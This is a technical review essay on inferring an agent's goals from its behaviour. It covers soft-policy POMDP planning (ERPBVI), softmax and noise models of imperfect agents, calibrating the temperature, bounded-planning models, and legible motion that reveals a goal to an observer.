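An agent that sees the state needs one value per state, but an agent in a POMDP needs a value for each of infinitely many beliefs. Planners compute these values using alpha vectors. An alpha vector lists a plan's total reward for each possible true state, and the average of these rewards, weighted by the agent's belief, is the plan's value at that belief. With one move left in the Tiger problem, opening the right-hand door has the vector (10, −100), meaning a reward of 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. If the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is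 on the left, the value of opening that door is −6.5.

Point-based value iteration (PBVI), an established planner, computes the best vector at a sample of beliefs. At any other belief it uses whichever stored vector gives the highest value. Delecki and colleagues' version, entropy-regularized point-based value iteration (ERPBVI), keeps a separate set of vectors for each action, because a soft policy needs the values of all the actions and not just the best. It starts with the agent's initial belief and vectors that underestimate every value, and then repeats these steps:

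1. Back up. For each sampled belief b, each action a and each observation o, find the next belief b′. For every action the agent could take at b′, pick the vector from that action's set with the highest value there. PBVI would keep only the best of these vectors. ERPBVI blends them, weighting each by the softmax probability of its action. The reward for a, plus the discounted average of the blends over next states and observations, gives a new vector for a.
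2. Prune. Remove vectors that do not have the highest value in their set at any belief. Solving a set of linear programs finds them.
3. Expand. From each sampled belief, work out where every action and observation would lead, and add the resulting belief that is farthest from those already in the sample.

When the planner stops, it applies the softmax rule to the action values at the agent's current belief. An earlier method, in *Anderson Acceleration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), also combined alpha vectors with entropy, but it built on an approximation that treats the state as visible after the next action and therefore assigns no value to gathering information.

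The backup that Delecki and colleagues print omits a λH term. The soft value is a curve over beliefs, and the blended vector matches its slope at b′ but not its height. The vector's value there is the average Q, which is lower than the log-sum-exp by exactly λH. For the Tiger agent with one move left, the printed backup gives −2.4 instead of 0.4. At the junction it would give 50/50, the answer that soft planning should avoid. Adding λH to every entry of the blended vector corrects the height, because the probabilities in a belief add up to one.

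The pseudocode omits the same term as the printed formula. If the program behind the published experiments does too, the agent in them foresees its own random choices but gets no entropy bonus for them. Including the bonus can make the agent seem to value information slightly less. In a two-move Tiger problem with a penalty of only 20 for the tiger's door and λ = 5, the agent listens first with probability 0.81 under the printed formula and 0.73 with the bonus included. Opening a door at once leaves the agent ignorant for its second move, when its options are closer in value and the bonus is therefore larger.

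### Why the agent sometimes takes a worse action

The softmax rule gives the frequency of each action but doesn't explain why the agent ever takes a worse one. The agent may be making mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule for a person who settles for a good-enough average reward. Of all the policies that reach that average, the softmax has the highest entropy, so using it adds no further assumption about the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) surveys justifications of this kind but argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of how they fall short of the best choice.

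An agent that makes mistakes may know that it makes them. *Human irrationality* (2021) models such a person by replacing the maximum in the planning with a softmax-weighted average, so each later choice is valued at what the person will get on average, mistakes included. This agent tends to avoid places where a mistake would lose it a lot, while an agent with an entropy bonus values any extra option, even a bad one. The table gives the probability of going right at λ = 5 when left leads to a single route worth 10.

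| Routes on the right | Hard values softened afterwards | Agent foresees its slips | Agent gets an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worth 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Four worth 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| One worth 10, one worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2012), in *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, draw a similar contrast between two rules that agree in one-off decisions. An agent following one rule has a preference for flexibility, while an agent following the other penalises menus that contain undesirable options. An observer can therefore tell the two agents apart only by watching them choose between future menus.

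Another explanation is that the agent literally values entropy, meaning that it wants to keep its behaviour varied. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. Pitis defends the idea for designing agents, not as a description of people. He treats the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having the same lottery imposed from outside. If the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, and better actions are always more likely, then with three or more actions the policy has to be a softmax. A further condition ties each action's probability to the value lost by removing it, and this forces the bonus to be λ times the entropy. Pitis acknowledges that his argument assumes choice is valuable without explaining why.

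Rust's own explanation, from econometrics, is that the agent responds exactly to rewards that the observer cannot see, without making mistakes or having a taste for variety. Each action a has a hidden reward ε(a), such as a clear street or a sudden craving, which the agent knows before it chooses. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q + ε. If the hidden rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side) with mean zero and scale λ, the observer sees softmax probabilities. The average value of the best option is then the log-sum-exp, and the entropy bonus is the average hidden reward of the chosen action. An action that the observer expected with probability p has an average hidden reward of −λ log p when chosen. At λ = 5, that average is about 23 for an action with a probability of 1 per cent.

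Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* offers a related account, in which the agent gives up some utility to learn about its options before choosing. The resulting choice rule is a softmax adjusted for the agent's prior beliefs. Those beliefs can include that two buses differ only in colour, so adding a duplicate bus need not raise the probability of taking a bus. Rawat and Rust note that this models a single choice, and that extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the agent learns along the way.

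### What each explanation means for the observer

Kang proves that the taste for variety and the hidden rewards produce identical behaviour, given the Gumbel assumptions and matching scales. The two explanations therefore give the same goal posterior, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching the agent in that environment, however long they watch. An agent that makes mistakes and foresees them gives a different posterior whenever some actions lead to better menus than others.

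The explanations also differ in what someone should do with the inferred goal. If a helper closes three of the four equally good routes on the right, an agent that merely makes mistakes loses nothing. An agent that wants variety, or has private reasons to prefer a particular route today, loses λ log 4 on average when left with a single route at the second junction, or 6.9 at λ = 5. A helper who treats choices made for hidden reasons as mistakes will "correct" choices that were right.

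If temperature reflects the agent's mistakes, it should fall as the agent gets more practice. If it reflects reasons hidden from the observer, it should fall when the observer records more of what the agent can see, even though the agent has not changed.

However, hidden rewards are a poor substitute for observations that the observer missed. Rust's model draws new hidden rewards at every step, independently of the last. He and Rawat call this assumption restrictive and say it is needed to keep the computation manageable. But a growl that only the agent heard changes the agent's belief and pushes several later actions in the same direction. An observer who treats those actions as independent counts the same growl several times and can become confident of the wrong goal.

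## Why a less committed model of the agent infers goals more accurately

An observer's model of an agent can be less committed than the agent itself. The model is a policy for each candidate goal, and the observer uses it only to judge how surprising each action would be under that goal. Softening the model does not change what the agent does, so whether an agent that acts more randomly reveals its goal is a separate question. Softening often helps because real agents do things that no hard policy predicts, and the observer has to allow for those actions without ruling out the true goal.

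### One stutter by a careless pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing can step forward, stay put or step back, and an observer gives equal prior probability to two goals. A careless pedestrian wants to get across, and values the three actions at 0, −1 and −2. A careful one slightly prefers to wait, and values them at −0.1, 0 and −0.2. For simplicity, these values stay the same at every step. The pedestrian is careless, and the observer sees forward, forward, stay, forward.

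| Temperature λ | Probability of "careless" after two steps forward | After the stay | After the last step forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At λ = 0.1 the observer starts out more confident than in any other row, but a single pause then drops the probability of the true goal well below one half. For the careless pedestrian, staying is worse than the best action by 1, which is ten times λ, so the softmax gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Each further step forward multiplies the odds in favour of the true goal by only about four, so the pedestrian would have to take four more steps to bring the observer back to even odds.

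The probability of an action under the true goal can't exceed 1, so a correct prediction can only increase support for that goal by a limited amount. But a committed model can make this probability arbitrarily close to 0, so a single wrong prediction can remove almost all support for the true goal.

Too much softness does less harm than too little. At λ = 100, all three actions are about equally likely under both goals, so they give almost no evidence about which goal the agent has. The observer would need about 230 actions in the same mix to become as sure as it is after four actions at λ = 1, but it would not become confident of the wrong goal in the meantime.

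Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this asymmetry to argue that an observer who can't estimate β (1/λ) well should guess low. They prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also argue that a low β does little harm when the person chooses perfectly, because the true reward function is then still a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β is. But that proof omits the denominator of the softmax. When the denominator is included, doubling every reward makes the same perfect choice more likely, so the true function is not generally the best fit. Their simulations still support guessing low, because overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it.

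### The goal-inference experiments of Delecki and colleagues

Delecki and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on agents that act on beliefs, using ERPBVI, their planner for soft policies. In one test, an agent in a grid heads for one of two cells by the far walls. In the other, a pedestrian at a crosswalk gets noisy observations of an oncoming car's position. The pedestrian incurs a large penalty for being hit in one version of the crosswalk and no penalty in the other. The car brakes with probability 0.5 while the pedestrian is at the roadside and 0.9 once they are in the street.

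The agents in both tests followed hard policies but took a random action half the time. Two observers saw the start of 1,000 tracks (the first 5 steps on the grid or the first 10 at the crosswalk) and picked the goal with the highest likelihood for each track. One observer used ERPBVI's policies, and the baseline observer applied a softmax to the hard values from ordinary PBVI. Each method ran at ten temperatures from 0.01 to 100 on the grid, and at nine from 0.0001 to 10,000 at the crosswalk.

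The results are plotted as true-positive rates against false-positive rates, with no table of figures. On the grid, ERPBVI had more true positives and fewer false positives than the other method at low temperatures, but neither did better than chance at high temperatures. The gap was larger at the crosswalk.

Their explanation is the stutter. A careless pedestrian should always walk forward, so a committed model gives carelessness very little probability after any pause. But an observer using that model would then answer "safe" too often, and the plot suggests the opposite. A "positive" in the plot is an answer of "safe", and six of the nine baseline points lie on top of each other at the lower left, where the observer hardly ever gives that answer. The large penalty may explain this. It makes a random step into traffic look almost impossible for a safe pedestrian, so a few such steps would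 make the safe goal very improbable. The committed model would still be giving too much weight to slips, but these slips would count against the safe goal, which has the higher stakes.

The baseline was also soft, so the experiment compares softness during planning with softness added afterwards, not soft models with hard ones. If the program omits the entropy bonus, as the printed algorithm does, ERPBVI differs slightly from the soft planner in the theory.

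### Planning with a wrong world model

In a second set of experiments, which had no observer, Delecki and colleagues planned with one world model and ran the policy in a world that differed from it. The Tiger agent's plan assumed that it would hear correctly 85 per cent of the time. The grid agent's plan assumed that it would never slip, with a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the failure cells along the way. The table shows the largest gain in average return over ordinary PBVI across the 30 temperatures tested.

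| Problem | What the world was really like | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Hearing right 90% of the time | 0 |
| Tiger | 70% | 11.81 |
| Tiger | 60% | 22.62 |
| Grid | Moves fail 10% of the time | 0.03 |
| Grid | 30% | 0.09 |
| Grid | 50% | 0.06 |

When the agent hears correctly 60 per cent of the time, waiting until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other and then opening a door loses nearly 6 per step on average, while listening forever would lose only 1. Almost anything that makes the agent open doors less often will therefore help it. When the agent's hearing was better than planned for, a softer policy gained nothing. On the grid, a failed move leaves the agent one cell behind where it believes it is, and it can't see its position, so a route through a narrow gap between failure cells becomes dangerous. The softer policy sometimes avoids the gap by taking a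 longer route.

All of these gains are at the best temperature, which someone who didn't know the error could not have chosen in advance. The useful temperatures were near 1 for Tiger and 0.02 for the grid. They are closer as a share of the largest penalty in each problem, at 1 and 2 per cent, but two problems are too few to establish a rule.

Neither set of experiments tested an observer who must infer the goal of an agent with a false world model, since the observer in the goal tests knew everything except the goal. Ghosal and colleagues tested a closer case, using agents that see the state. Their simulated "optimists" overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and an observer tried to infer what they wanted using a softmax model. Fitting the model's temperature to the optimists' behaviour worked no better than using the default of 1.

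### Writing the noise into the model

Delecki and colleagues never gave their observers the model that was true of their agents, a hard policy with a random action half the time. For the pedestrian, that model gives each goal's best action a probability of 2/3 and the other two actions 1/6 each. Every action then multiplies the odds by four in favour of the goal it fits best. Three actions that fit careless and one that fits careful leave odds of 16 to 1 for careless, or a probability of 0.94. For agents of this kind, 0.94 is correct, and the 0.84 from the softmax at λ = 1 is too low.

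A random floor also makes a committed softmax more accurate. At λ = 0.1, mixing in a 10 per cent chance of a random action raises the final probability of "careless" from 0.005 to 0.72. The floor limits how much any one surprising action can count against a hypothesis, and the model can still make sharp predictions the rest of the time. The pedestrian example therefore favours any model that keeps surprising actions possible, whether or not it has a high temperature.

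Such floors are common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early one, which assumes that people comparing two options answer at random 10 per cent of the time. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) mixes a softmax with a uniform "trembling hand" to learn which steps of a task must come before others. Without the uniform component, one log entry in the wrong order would reduce the likelihood of the true ordering to zero. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) starts with a formulation that either accepts or rejects each goal, then modifies it to give some probability to tracks that a goal explains imperfectly.

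A probability floor has the weakness of making all mistakes equally likely. It assigns the same probability to a pedestrian hesitating as to one stepping in front of a lorry.

### Agents that plan too little

Many mistakes come from poor plans, not from slips in carrying them out. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that searches for a plan until it has examined a limited number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The limit varies at random and averages 38 states. The agent carries out its plans faithfully, so in this model a detour results from a poor plan.

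The main example is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one run, the agent passes a key, finds that it needs it, and turns back. An observer with a softmax model keeps favouring the wrong gem for some time after the turn, because that model gives a fairly high probability to undoing a step by mistake. The observer with the planning model switches to the right gem. In another run, the agent uses its only key too early and can no longer reach any gem. By then the softmax observer has wrongly settled on the red gem, and further actions don't change its estimate, while the planning model correctly identifies the blue one.

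Human judgements of these ten tracks, six of which included mistakes or failures, correlated more strongly with the planning model's inferences (0.89) than with the softmax model's (0.51). The sample was small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

The planning model does less well on plain accuracy. The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a suboptimal track.

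| Problem (number of goals) | Limited planning | Softmax | Softmax with hints | Extra length of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Keys and gems (3) | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The plain softmax did badly outside the taxi problem mostly because there were too many states to compute values for. The "hints" listed the states that occur in the test tracks, which no real observer would know. For each goal, the last method takes the agent's path so far, adds the best way to finish, and compares the total length with that of the best plan from the start. The goal's probability falls exponentially with the extra length.

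Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated these tracks with their own planning model at the settings the observer assumed, which should have favoured that model. The extra-length method still beat it on all four problems. That method is also a soft model, but it applies the softness to whole plans rather than single actions. It performed better, but it took up to 30 times as much computation and assumes every goal can still be reached. After the wasted key, it again assigns the three gems equal probability.

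An explicit model of mistakes can also be wrong. In the blocks problem, accuracy fell from 77 to 33 per cent when the observer assumed the agent judged its progress by a cruder rule than it used. The model did better on tracks made by five human players, with an accuracy of 79 per cent for the gems and 73 per cent for the blocks.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the clearest reason to model planning. Its example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue one whenever the route to the orange one is hard to find. A softmax can't account for the switch, because it depends only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to discover. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas instead infer a planning budget along with the goals. For simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze,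 their model predicted 44 per cent of next actions, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax with a fitted temperature.

Those agents were short-sighted planners of the kind the model describes. With data from people, the advantage almost disappeared. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, inferring a budget for each level of player skill identified the colour 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.9 for a fitted temperature. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the games by difficulty instead, the fitted temperature did better, at 83.5 per cent to 82.7. In chess, the budget model beat a rival that fitted a different search setting by at most about half a percentage point. The inferred budgets were still informative, since they were larger for stronger chess players and longer time limits.

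An observer can learn an agent's planning limits only in environments where those limits change its behaviour. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that pay to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then choose a path through it. An observer who knew the rewards tried to infer whether the agent was planning one, two or three steps ahead. The observer's accuracy was at chance (one third) in a tree two levels deep, 60 per cent in trees three levels deep and 72 per cent in trees six levels deep.

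Forgetting also causes mistakes, and it is more relevant to agents that act on beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model an agent whose memories of past observations decay, so that it acts sensibly on a mistaken belief. After watching fewer than 100 steps in a simulated maze, their observer could work out how fast the agent forgot. The observer already knew the agent's goal, so the experiment did not test how well it could infer the goal and the rate of forgetting together.

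### Choosing the temperature

Most observers will still use a softmax and have to set λ. For example, the recent *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* infers goals and beliefs together, and keeps both the softmax and its temperature.

The most direct way to estimate β is to watch the agent pursue a goal the observer already knows. Ghosal and colleagues had simulated and real people act on known reward functions, then picked the β that made their choices most likely. For a single repeated decision, this means picking the temperature at which the model would lose as much reward on average as the person did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows that each average loss corresponds to exactly one temperature. If we knew that the pedestrian was careless, staying once in four actions would lose an average of 0.25 per action, which gives λ ≈ 0.66.

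That kind of calibration isn't always possible, because it requires someone to want a particular thing on request. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the rationality coefficient can't be identified without a known reward function, because behaviour reveals it only relative to the scale of the rewards. But an observer with a fixed list of goals, and fixed values for each, can treat λ as one more unknown. Suppose the observer in the pedestrian example considers λ equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 100. The four actions then raise the probability that λ = 1 to 0.71, and averaging over all three values of λ gives "careless" a probability of 0.70. That is lower than the 0.84 the observer would get by knowing that λ is 1, but far higher than the 0.005 from wrongly assuming that it is 0.1.

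The same temperature can also produce different amounts of randomness for different goals. The careful pedestrian's values are spread only a tenth as widely as the careless one's. At λ = 1 the careful pedestrian therefore acts almost at random, losing 93 per cent of what a random walker with the same goal would lose, compared with 42 per cent for the careless one. To imitate an agent that acts at random half the time, the softmax needs a temperature of about 1.2 for the careless goal and 0.12 for the careful one. A random floor doesn't have this problem, because it sets the share of actions taken at random, whatever the scale of the rewards.

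Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration with seven people, who gave demonstrations by steering through a small grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β separately for each kind of feedback improved what the observer learned from the demonstrations, which were hard to give, and did no harm with the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulation, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were erratic, but less informative when they were reliable. A wrong β can therefore lead an observer to request the less informative kind of feedback, as well as to misinterpret the feedback it gets.

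### Errors that no temperature fixes

A softmax can't represent some systematic biases, because it assigns probabilities to actions only by their value. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although a route that starts eastwards is just as short. If this person sets off east, they are probably going to work. A softmax over walking time gives the two grocery routes equal probability at every temperature, so it can't take this habit into account.

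Elhadad and colleagues instead learn a policy for each goal from examples of the agent pursuing it. In a small grid where agents had habits of this kind, the method recognised goals almost perfectly, while a softmax over learned action values scored 0.3 to 0.5 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall. The gains were about 0.1 to 0.3 for agents that were merely inefficient. On clean, optimal behaviour by a robot arm, the learned policies did no better than conventional ones and sometimes slightly worse. The method also needs recorded behaviour from agents with the same habits, labelled with the correct goal.

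Inference gets worse when errors outnumber correct choices. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a simulated judge that compared pairs of answers and preferred the one showing a cognitive bias three times out of four. The softmax then fits a reward gap of λ log 3 in favour of the biased answer. Adjusting λ changes the size of the gap but never its direction. Language models trained on these judgements gave the correct answer about 1.7 per cent of the time at every fixed temperature, down from 42.4 per cent before training.

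Using a different temperature for each judgement did work. A second language model estimated how likely the preferred answer was to reflect a bias, and the researchers gave suspect judgements a high temperature so that they counted for little. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent. The improvement depended on how well the second model detected each bias. It exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model detected more than 85 per cent of the time, and was at most 1 point for the four it could hardly detect.

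## When an agent's own randomness reveals its goals and when it hides them

If the agent actually follows a soft policy, and is not just modelled as doing so, its randomness can make its goal easier or harder to infer. Its random choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another, which a hard policy never does, but they also make it harder to see which action it prefers. An agent that knows it is being watched can also choose its actions to reveal or hide its goal.

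### What choice frequencies reveal

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions at the same belief cancels their shared denominator. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and multiplying by λ then gives

λ log[π(a | b) / π(a′ | b)] = Q(b, a) − Q(b, a′).

So the relative frequency of two actions shows how much more the agent values one than the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states this relation for λ = 1, as the first step in inferring rewards from behaviour. The observer can recover only the differences between action values, not the values themselves.

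With λ = 5, one move left and one growl heard on the left, the earlier Tiger agent opens the right-hand door a quarter of the time and otherwise listens. The formula gives 5 × log(0.25/0.75) ≈ −5.5, so opening is worth 5.5 less to the agent than listening. Listening costs 1, so opening must be worth −6.5. An observer who knows that the prize is worth 10 and that growls are 85 per cent reliable can then work out that the agent counts the tiger as −100. A hard agent would listen every time, so the observer would learn only that it counts the tiger as worse than about −63. The calculation requires comparing choices made at the same belief, so an observer who did not know about the growl would get the wrong answer.

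Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one candidate goal, the better action is worth 1 more than the other, and under a rival goal the same action is worth 3 more. A hard agent would take the better action every time under either goal, so no number of observations would distinguish the two goals. A soft agent with λ = 1 takes it with probability 0.73 under the first goal and 0.95 under the second.

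Most of the evidence comes from the worse action. Each time the agent takes the better action, the odds shift towards the larger gap by a factor of only 1.3, whereas each worse action shifts them towards the smaller gap by a factor of 5.7. If the gap is really 1, the evidence for it averages about 0.27 nats per action. A nat is a unit of evidence on a natural-logarithm scale, and 0.69 nats doubles the odds. At that rate, the observer needs about 11 actions to get from even odds to 19 to 1.

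If the goals instead disagree about which action is better, each by a margin of 1, a hard agent reveals its goal with one action. A soft agent takes the action its goal favours with probability 0.73, so one action gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, and 27 per cent of the time those odds favour the wrong goal. The next table shows the average evidence per action, in nats, when the true gap is 1.

| Temperature λ | Goals that rank the actions alike (gaps of 1 and 3) | Goals that rank them oppositely (gap of 1 each way) |
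|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Randomness in an agent's choices helps an observer judge how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but makes it harder to tell which action it prefers. In this example, strength is easiest to judge near λ = 0.6, because a more careful agent hardly ever takes the worse action and a more random one chooses almost evenly under both goals.

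All these figures assume that the observer knows λ, because behaviour reveals the gaps only relative to λ. With three or more actions, the observer can compare the gaps without knowing λ, because their ratios do not depend on it. To state the size of any gap, the observer has to calibrate λ or fix it by convention. The gaps are also differences in action value, which includes future rewards, so recovering the reward function takes further assumptions.

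The strength of a preference matters most when the world changes. An appendix to *Human irrationality* gives roughly this example. An agent is offered a sure reward of θ and always takes it. Later the sure reward disappears, and the agent must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of θ and a 60 per cent chance of losing 1. The gamble is worth taking only if θ is above 1.5. If the agent followed a hard policy, its earlier choices would be the same for every positive θ, so an observer could not tell from them whether it should take the gamble.

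### Imperfect agents that are easier to read

*Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, proves an extreme version of the same point. An agent chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth θ, a whole number from 1 up to some limit. A hard agent always takes the second action and reveals nothing about θ, while a soft agent's choice probabilities identify θ exactly. The proof assumes the observer knows those probabilities, but estimating them can take a very large number of observations. At λ = 1, a soft agent with θ = 10 takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so telling 10 from 11 at odds of 19 to 1 would take more than 170,000 observed choices on average.

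They also ran simulations with realistic amounts of data, using 20 small random worlds with ten states and two actions each. Each of three states carried one of four reward sizes, which made 64 possible reward functions. The simulated agents were either perfectly rational or had one of eight imperfections, such as softmax choice, optimism or short-sightedness, at various strengths. An observer who knew the exact imperfection watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the posterior over reward functions. The score was the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the observer gave to the true reward function.

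With enough data, seven of the eight imperfections gave a lower loss than perfect rationality at at least one strength. The exception was a bias that compresses large gains and losses and gives extra weight to losses. After 30 steps, the most informative agents were optimists, who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Agents who thought every possible outcome of an action was almost equally likely came second, and softmax agents at λ = 0.1 came third. The comparison slightly favours the imperfect agents because it used the best strength found for each imperfection.

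A second test used a grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. A soft agent makes fewer mistakes as the rewards grow, so it behaves differently when both are 4 than when both are 1. The perfectly rational agent behaves the same way in both cases.

The third test had no random choices. A simulated driver had to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer tried to tell which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, and the observer's loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing among the four weights. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The loss fell to 0.690 for three steps and 0.824 for five, equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of 0.50 and 0.44 respectively. Behaviour that varied with the goal helped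 the observer, and randomness is only one way to produce that variation.

Observers benefit from an agent's imperfection when they know what form it takes. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every agent as a softmax chooser at λ = 0.1, the damage to its inferences far exceeded the differences between one imperfection and another. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. With 64 equally likely reward functions, its loss in those cases would be above log 64, or 4.16, which is the loss from keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent on the ice walks to a small reward nearby because it does not look far enough ahead to consider the large one. The softmax observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

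A roughly correct model of the agent's imperfection was often good enough. Observers who knew the kind of imperfection but misjudged its strength, or who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, usually did much better than observers who assumed softmax choice. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. People who want to be understood already have ways to make their goals clear that do not depend on a bias.

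### Showing a goal on purpose

An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three cells wide and two high. There is a possible goal in each top corner, and the agent wants the left one. Going left then up is as short as going up then left, so an agent that only wants to arrive can choose between them at random. But a first step up fits both goals and leaves the observer's probability for the left goal at 0.5, while a first step left makes the observer nearly certain of it. An agent that wants to be understood should therefore always go left first, which makes its behaviour less random and reveals more about its goal.

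*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion from predictable motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, so P(goal | motion) is high early on. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect, so P(motion | goal) is high. In the small grid, the two routes to the left-hand corner are equally predictable, but only one is legible from the first step. Sometimes the most predictable motion is also the most legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor, where walking efficiently towards one end rules out heading for the other.

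When a robot reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, the two properties conflict. A straight reach is the most predictable but fits both objects for much of the way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume an observer who judges each object by how much longer the path so far makes the trip to it, much like the extra-length method described earlier. Their legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part. The planner starts from the straight reach and repeatedly adjusts the path to raise this score. As a result, the hand swings wide, away from the wrong object, without being explicitly programmed to exaggerate.

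They tested this with 432 people online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and earned more points for earlier correct answers. These participants averaged 6.75 points for the legible motion and 5.73 for the direct one, a small but statistically significant difference. Random guessing would have earned 2.5.

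Other participants rated how well each motion matched what they had expected. Overall, the direct reach scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but it did not score higher for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come round the side to avoid knocking over the other object. A robot can't move predictably, or exaggerate its motion usefully, without a model of what its observer expects.

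Another weakness of the score is that it can keep rising as the path swings wider if the model considers only two possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when the motion became too strange, people were more inclined to think that the robot was doing something else entirely, and they understood it less well. The planner therefore needs a limit on how inefficient the path may become.

People signal in a similar way without any planner. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses among paths according to what a learner would infer:

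P(path | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

Here P(goal | path) is the posterior of a learner who thinks the teacher is just doing the task with an ordinary soft policy, and α controls how strongly the teacher favours the clearest path. The teacher's policy may still be soft, but it now weights paths by clarity instead of reward.

In their first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half were told only to reach the goal, and the other half had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the route mattered, the group showing a partner took the clearer approach an average of 1.82 times per goal, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The group showing a partner also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

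The second experiment, with another 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe to step on or would lose them points. People who had to teach a partner which colours were safe went out of their way to step on several safe colours. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for people who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues' teaching model fitted the teachers' behaviour better than an ordinary soft policy did, even with no upper limit on the policy's temperature, though an observer could mistake the detours for noise. Extra steps carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points.

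A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, also recovered the tile rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. The researchers probably helped by not allowing the algorithm to give any coloured tile a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from the looping back that people enjoyed standing on orange tiles.

### Planning for an observer who sees only part of the scene

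An agent has more to plan for when the observer can't see it all the time. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) reverses the usual POMDP setup. The agent sees everything, including what the observer sees, but the observer sees only part of what happens. The agent can therefore track the observer's goal posterior as it acts. Each step carries a penalty that grows as that posterior gets further from certainty about the true goal, and moving adds a small penalty.

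In one maze with three possible goals, the observer can see only a single row of cells. To show that it wants the left-hand goal, the agent walks to the leftmost visible cell, then steps out of sight and back several times before going on to the goal. Disappearing from that cell signals the left-hand goal because an agent bound for another goal would probably have reappeared in the next cell along. The agent's total penalty was 3.59, compared with 4.12 for an agent that took the shortest route and ignored the observer. Its penalty for moving was only slightly higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.13. In another maze, where the observer had just a 50 per cent chance of noticing the agent in a visible cell, the agent chose a longer route with more visible cells.

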